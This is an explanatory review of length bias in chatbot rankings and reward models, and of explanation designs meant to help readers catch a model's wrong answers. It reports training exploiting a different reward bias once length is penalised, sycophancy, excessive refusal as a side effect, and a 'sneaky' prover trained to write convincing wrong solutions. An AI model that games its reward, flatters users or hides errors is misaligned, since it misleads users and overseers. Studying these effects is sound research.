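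Rankings can reduce developers' reward for wordiness by adjusting for length. AlpacaEval has a model judge compare chatbots' answers to general requests, and in 2024 Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-adjusted version. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, the adjustment raised AlpacaEval's agreement with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' choices, from 0.94 to 0.98 (1 is perfect). Open models with preference training lost the most from the adjustment.

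The closer agreement suggests that the judge had favoured length more than users did, because removing an effect that both rankings shared equally should not have brought them closer. But Arena users may favour length too, so agreement with them doesn't show that a ranking is free of length bias. As described earlier, the adjustment can also remove credit for useful content that takes more words.

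DatologyAI, the company behind *Brevity*, points out that halving a model's output roughly halves the cost and the waiting time, and saves even more when answers are long. It cites a Nous Research finding that leading closed models use substantially fewer tokens than open ones, and suggests that companies paying to run their own models have more reason to keep them brief. That is plausible, but closed models may differ in other ways, and DatologyAI sells data curation as a way to shorten output. Lower costs per token can also encourage more use. Google reported processing 480 trillion tokens a month in 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in 2026, though this increase includes more users and requests as well as any change in answer length.

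Users who complain about long answers or ask for shorter ones also discourage answers from getting longer, but their complaints may not reach the preference data. Asking a chatbot to be brief shortens its answer to that request, but the reward model doesn't change unless the developer collects such requests and trains on them. An annotator who spends a few minutes comparing two answers may also mind length less than a user who reads long answers all day.

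### When a length penalty creates a different problem

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else changes when training penalises length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, using a Skywork reward model and GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each version four times.

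They tested the trained models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, the model also stated the probability that its answer was right. The figures for the trained models are averages over four runs, and the row for excess confidence is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | Before training | No length penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
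|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Stated confidence minus accuracy (points) | 25 | 24 | 30 | 43 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

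The penalty shortened answers, and accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions held steady. But with the larger penalty, the model got far fewer trivia questions right, and its confidence rose slightly and became less useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A developer who checked only length and MMLU accuracy would have missed these problems. The smaller penalty produced changes in the same direction, but they were mostly within the range of chance.

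Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that when a correction removes one way of earning reward, training exploits another. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging adds words, and that reward models wrongly score the resulting, more confident answers as better. This fits the findings of Leng and colleagues and of Fein and colleagues, whose five reward models (three of them from the Skywork family) all gave lower scores to expressions of doubt.

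The growth calculation shows how a penalty on one feature can change another. If $n$ is the length of an answer and $f$ is some other feature of it, deducting $p$ per token changes the average of $f$ by

$$-\frac{p\,\text{cov}(n,f)}{\lambda}$$

The covariance $\text{cov}(n,f)$ is positive if longer answers from the starting model tend to have more of the feature, and negative if they tend to have less. Suppose stated confidence has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of −0.2 with length, because longer answers hedge more. With $s=100$, the covariance is −200. If $p$ is 0.002 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty makes answers 200 tokens shorter and raises stated confidence by 4 percentage points, even though the penalty does not include confidence.

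The formula predicts the direction of such changes better than their size. Lamparth and colleagues' larger penalty was 0.08 per token, and their $\lambda$ was 0.02. If the answers had a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the formula would predict a reduction of 10,000 tokens. The actual reduction was 34 tokens. Answer length can't fall below zero, and training ended after 600 steps, probably long before it reached the optimum. The 200 tokens per round in the earlier example may be just as unrealistic.

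The evidence that confidence took the place of length is also weaker than the name suggests. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not report whether the shorter answers contained fewer hedges, so the proposed mechanism remains a hypothesis. The damage also varied between runs, with a 95% interval for trivia accuracy of 29% to 52%.

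A length penalty can also change other features of answers. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight models to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so by the covariance formula, a length penalty could make a chatbot more likely to tell people they are right. But penalising length doesn't always make a model more confident. In the GRPO experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned an answer when a user questioned it. Lamparth and colleagues also cite Miao and colleagues, who used a similar penalty with other models in 2025 and found that the remaining problem was excessive refusal to answer.

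Checking the reward model in advance may not reveal these side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with an artificial example in which the reward model, the correction and the test data stay the same while the starting model varies. Depending on the starting model, the correction makes the answers better or worse, and in either case it may or may not shift another feature that shouldn't count towards quality. The outcome depends on how length relates to other features in the starting model's answers, and a fixed set of test answers from elsewhere doesn't show that relationship.

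Across five reward models, a published method for removing length bias cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a chatbot's answer is judged against other answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of the four, this new bias was stronger than the original one. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or choose among its answers, then measuring confidence, sycophancy and accuracy as well as length. None of the 30 bias-correction studies they reviewed reported enough of these results to show that a correction had worked without side effects.

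The runs without a length penalty are the most direct evidence on whether the biases compound. If preference training made answers both longer and more confident, length and stated confidence should have risen together. Answers grew by about 12 tokens, but stated confidence stayed about the same (80%, compared with 81% for the starting model), as did accuracy and calibration. Meta had already preference-trained this model, so the runs resemble a further round on an already overconfident model. Leng and colleagues found that calibration worsened, but they started from models without such training. Together, the results would fit a bias that a model acquires early and that later rounds don't increase.

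However, Lamparth and colleagues' runs are only weak evidence against accumulation. The runs were short, and the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens during training. Answers started at an average of about 200 tokens, so they had little room to grow. A test of accumulation would need several rounds of training without such a cap, each starting from the previous round's model.

The study also measured only the model's stated confidence, so it can't show how readers would respond. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, shorter explanations lowered readers' confidence and more certain wording raised it, so the two effects might partly cancel out. Even if readers' confidence didn't change, they would overestimate the model's accuracy on these trivia questions by 15 more points, because its accuracy fell by that much.

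## Explanation designs meant to expose wrong answers

A developer can change the kind of explanation readers see instead of training a model to write less. A design meant to expose wrong answers should help readers tell them from right ones, not just make readers more sceptical of both.

The sensitivity $d'$ and the criterion $c$ measure these two effects separately. $d'$ rises when readers get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and $c$ rises when they accept fewer answers, whether correct or wrong. The values below are rough calculations from each study's averages.

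### Arguments for both sides

A one-sided explanation supports the model's answer whether or not that answer is right. A dual explanation also gives reasons against the answer. This should help readers spot wrong answers if the model's arguments for the wrong side are less convincing.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested two-sided explanations in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using the version of GPT-3.5 available in July and August 2023. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. One true claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons and has been visited by only one spacecraft. Half of the claims were false, and the people who wrote them had tried to fool others. The model could draw on ten Wikipedia passages per claim, and it judged 78% of the claims correctly. Each of the five groups in the table had 16 people.

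| What participants saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

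Showing people arguments for both sides, rather than a one-sided explanation, raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points when the model was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the model was right. Both differences were statistically significant. But $d'$ was almost the same, so people became less inclined to follow the model without getting better at judging when to follow it. By these figures, one-sided explanations lead to more correct judgments overall when the model is right more than 60% of the time.

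People who read a one-sided explanation also saw the model's verdict, while those who read both sides did not. Leaving out the verdict could have reduced agreement by itself.

When people explained how they had decided between the two sides, they most often mentioned which was more convincing (41.8% of responses). Convincingness is a poor guide when a model can invent evidence. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The argument for the claim, which presented this ranking as a fact from Wikipedia, sounded as sure as the argument against it, which correctly ranked him fifth.

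In another 26.9% of responses, people noticed that both sides supported the same answer. This useful clue appeared because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side. A newer model that follows instructions more reliably might not provide it, so two-sided explanations could help readers less as models improve.

The Wikipedia passages gave a somewhat higher $d'$ than either kind of explanation, but each group made only about 70 judgments on claims that the model got wrong, so differences of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation. People who read passages were also more confident than those who read explanations, whether or not they judged correctly. The length of the text (almost 1,900 words for ten passages) may have contributed to that confidence, and so may its source, Wikipedia.

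### Dual explanations compared with reasoning traces

Palod and colleagues tested dual explanations in May 2026 with newer models and harder questions. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest varied. A related model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc and dual explanations.

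| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

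The accuracy figures are slightly inconsistent across the paper's tables. Calculating $d'$ from the reported recall (the share of right answers accepted) and accuracy instead gives 0.19 for the answer alone, 0.58 for traces and 0.54 for dual explanations.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only dual explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They point out that this was the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. But people who read dual explanations were no more accurate than people who read full traces, and their $d'$ was about the same. The main difference was that trace readers accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

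The significance tests don't show an advantage over traces either. In a regression that allows for differences between participants and between questions, accuracy did not differ significantly between dual explanations and traces ($p=0.933$). People accepted fewer wrong answers with dual explanations than with traces, but this difference could be due to chance ($p=0.139$). The difference between dual and post-hoc explanations was significant ($p=0.017$).

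Dual explanations also led to significantly better accuracy than the answer alone ($p=0.032$). The researchers did not report the same test for traces, although the improvement was about as large. Even the result for dual explanations is uncertain, because the simple difference in accuracy was 7.3 percentage points with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The regression gives a narrower interval than the raw counts would, which is odd because allowing for repeated judgments by the same person normally widens an interval.

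The researchers also split the results by how well participants thought they could solve each problem. The next table shows the percentage of answers participants judged correctly.

| Could the participant solve the problem? | Answer only | Post-hoc explanation | Trace summary | Full trace | Dual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
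| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

Dual explanations did best among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, but beat traces by only about two points. Traces did slightly better among people who could not solve it. People who believed they knew the answer did worst with dual explanations, perhaps because the objections made them doubt correct answers. This group's 61.5% may come from very few responses, since 8 out of 13 would give the same figure.

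An example from the study suggests why dual explanations don't help more. DeepSeek-R1 evaluated an integral correctly. The case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one half, but did not identify any actual mistake. A reader who can't solve the integral can't tell whether these warnings apply. If a model writes similar warnings about every answer, readers may become more sceptical but have no better basis for deciding which answers to reject.

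Dual explanations can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if the objections to wrong answers are more serious or easier to confirm than the objections to right ones. Before testing a design on readers, developers could collect objections to many right and wrong answers and have experts rate how serious each objection is, without telling them which answers are right.

The results also show that longer explanations don't always make people accept more answers. Dual explanations could have up to 500 words, twice the limit for post-hoc explanations, yet people accepted 57.3% of answers with dual explanations and 66.0% with post-hoc ones. If the extra length made answers more persuasive, that effect was weaker than the effect of the objections in the dual explanations.

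The choice between traces and dual explanations depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. If a model were right 90% of the time and readers behaved as they did in this study, they would judge about 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with dual explanations. But they would accept 54% of the wrong answers with traces and 47% with dual explanations, which could matter more for a medical question.

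### Highlights that link reasoning to the question

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept wrong answers because checking takes too much effort. If so, a design could help by making checking easier. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) does this by having a model mark the key facts in a question and the places in its reasoning where it uses them. Each fact and its later uses appear in the same colour.

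Sixty-three students each saw ten answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, with a limit of two minutes per answer. The answers came from a pool in which half were wrong. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw the same text without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |
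| Seconds per answer | 47 | 62 |
| $d'$ | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| $c$ | −0.45 | −0.11 |

The highlights saved time, but readers accepted 45% of wrong answers with them and 28% without. Part of the increase came from readers accepting more answers in general, but they also seem to have been worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the two groups were about equal in size, the increase in wrong answers accepted is larger than chance would usually produce, but the improvement on right answers is not.

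Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights still improve accuracy overall, because models are usually right. Based on the figures in the table, this holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, readers would judge about 82% of answers correctly with highlights and 78% without. However, with highlights they would still miss more of the errors that the highlights were supposed to expose.

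The problem may be that the highlights show where a fact came from, but not whether the model used it properly. Suppose a bathroom has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and the question asks for its area in square feet. An answer could highlight all three numbers correctly, then multiply 60 inches by 120 inches without converting the result to square feet. A reader who checks the coloured numbers will find that they all match. The two versions had the same words, so this experiment also shows that an answer can become more convincing without added length or content.

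### Interactive displays

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from displays that let readers work through a solution. The study used grade-school mathematics problems, including the one about the tiles. All three interactive displays put a summary of the problem next to the solution and gave each quantity its own colour. One showed the text a step at a time, another turned the steps into lines of simple code, and the third drew them as a diagram with arrows between the quantities.

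The researchers analysed data from 125 undergraduates, each of whom used one display to judge ten solutions. When participants thought a solution was wrong, they also had to identify the faulty step.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
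| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays significantly improved accuracy over plain text, although the differences in time could be due to chance. But nine of the ten solutions each person saw were wrong. Someone who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, more than the average for any of the displays.

Greater scepticism could therefore produce the whole improvement in accuracy. Suppose readers of plain text accepted 90% of right solutions and 28% of wrong ones. If a display made them more sceptical and they accepted 77% and 13%, their accuracy on this mix would rise from 74% to 86% while $d'$ stayed the same.

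The results for identifying the faulty step are more convincing, because readers can't find that step just by being sceptical. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a guess would be right about 14% to 25% of the time. People who used the diagram identified the faulty step much more often than people who read plain text, which suggests that they found more errors. However, each person saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the displays also made people reject correct answers.

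Another reason for caution is that the paper gives exactly the same test statistic for accuracy, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying mistake. The planted errors were also in solutions to problems that undergraduates can solve themselves. A diagram makes it easy to see that a calculation uses the wrong number, but it can't show a reader that a medical claim is false.

The one-step-at-a-time display used colours much as Nguyen and colleagues did, but had the opposite result for wrong answers. Presenting the steps separately may have made people read each one instead of just matching colours. The two studies also had very different proportions of wrong answers, and only Zhou and colleagues asked people to identify the faulty step. An experiment that varied the colours and the controls separately, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, could show what caused the difference.

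### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A developer can also train the model to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for grade-school mathematics, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. The prover's task is to convince the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role.

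Each round begins by training the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, including those from provers in earlier rounds. The researchers then train the prover against that verifier. If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for similar attempts, the reward in their most successful version is

$$R=\begin{cases}+V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

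The prover's task is to write right solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. Training on convincing errors from the sneaky role should make the verifier harder to fool. To earn its reward, the helpful prover then has to write solutions that the small verifier can recognise as correct.

The researchers compared this with training the prover only to get the right answer. This training made the prover very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at checking them. The longer text was plainly worse for readers, although the solutions also became stranger in other ways.

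The helpful prover's solutions stayed readable when it was trained with the verifier. By the end of training, contractors could check them about as well as the original model's solutions, and the prover had become much more accurate. It was still less accurate than the prover trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call the "legibility tax".

The contractors' accuracy on helpful solutions rose over the rounds of training, but they may not have become better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Someone who accepts every solution also becomes more accurate as the prover gets more problems right, unless the researchers keep the proportion of right solutions constant. The contractors' accuracy fell with the prover trained only for right answers, which is stronger evidence because accepting every solution would not have caused that decline.

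One risk of this approach is that the same training can evidently teach a model to hide its mistakes, even though a developer would release only the helpful version. Contractors got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, although this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed.

The method also has practical limits. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power in training. Training became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and the solutions were hard to read with one as large as the prover, though better settings might have helped. The reward also depends on knowing the right answer to each training problem, which is easy in arithmetic but much harder for open questions.

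*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. One model solves the problem in whatever way works best, and a second rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check. The second model must keep the first one's answer, so the rewrite can't reduce accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues had already suggested separating a model's reasoning from its proof that the answer is correct.

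The rewritten solution is a post-hoc explanation, because the answer is fixed before the second model starts writing. In Palod and colleagues' study, post-hoc explanations led people to accept slightly more wrong answers. For the new method to do better, its training has to make the rewrite of a wrong solution reveal the error. Researchers could test this by showing people the original and rewritten versions of both right and wrong solutions.

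### Asking readers to answer first

Other designs leave the explanation alone and try to make readers think before they accept it. In one, readers give their own answer before they see the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos call such measures cognitive forcing functions and argue in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that they can reduce overreliance on AI. Someone who has already chosen an answer will notice when the AI's answer differs, which gives them a reason to check.

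But less overreliance could again mean only that people reject more advice. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it even when the AI is right. In the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed, people who had answered first usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, even if the AI was right. Kim and colleagues' participants, who saw the AI's answer straight away, tended to agree with it. The studies differ in too many ways to show that answering first caused this difference, but the difference would fit with answering first mainly making people less willing to accept advice.

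Bo, Wan and Anderson, cited by Palod and colleagues, compared several measures meant to reduce overreliance on language models. The measures made people rely less on wrong advice but did not improve appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

Answering first also requires readers to produce an answer worth comparing with the model's. People who can't solve a problem have to guess, and a guess that differs from the model's answer is weak evidence that the model is wrong. The design seems more promising for professionals who check a model's work in their own field than for people who ask a chatbot about something they don't know.

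### Short answers with detail on request

A chatbot could give a short answer and show the full explanation only to readers who ask for it. This would reduce any effect of length on the confidence of readers who don't want the detail, while still letting others check the answer.

There is little evidence on whether layered explanations help readers catch errors. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of clinical decisions in which, they say, layered explanations reduced mental overload and supported appropriate reliance, but they don't give separate results for right and wrong advice. In their own study, readers could move through the steps at their own pace but had to judge the whole solution, so it didn't test what happens when people can skip the detail.

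Many people may never ask for the detail, just as most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source. Those who skip the explanation will miss any contradictions in it, and contradictions are one of the few signs of error that non-specialists can notice.

A direct test would compare three versions of the same right and wrong answers: a short answer alone, a short answer with detail on request, and the full explanation. The researchers would need to count everyone in each group, because people who choose to open the detail may already be more careful. If a quarter of readers opened it, and doing so made them 12 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer, acceptance of wrong answers would fall by only 3 points across the whole group. If about half of readers would otherwise accept a wrong answer, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 4,400 independent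 judgments of wrong answers per group.
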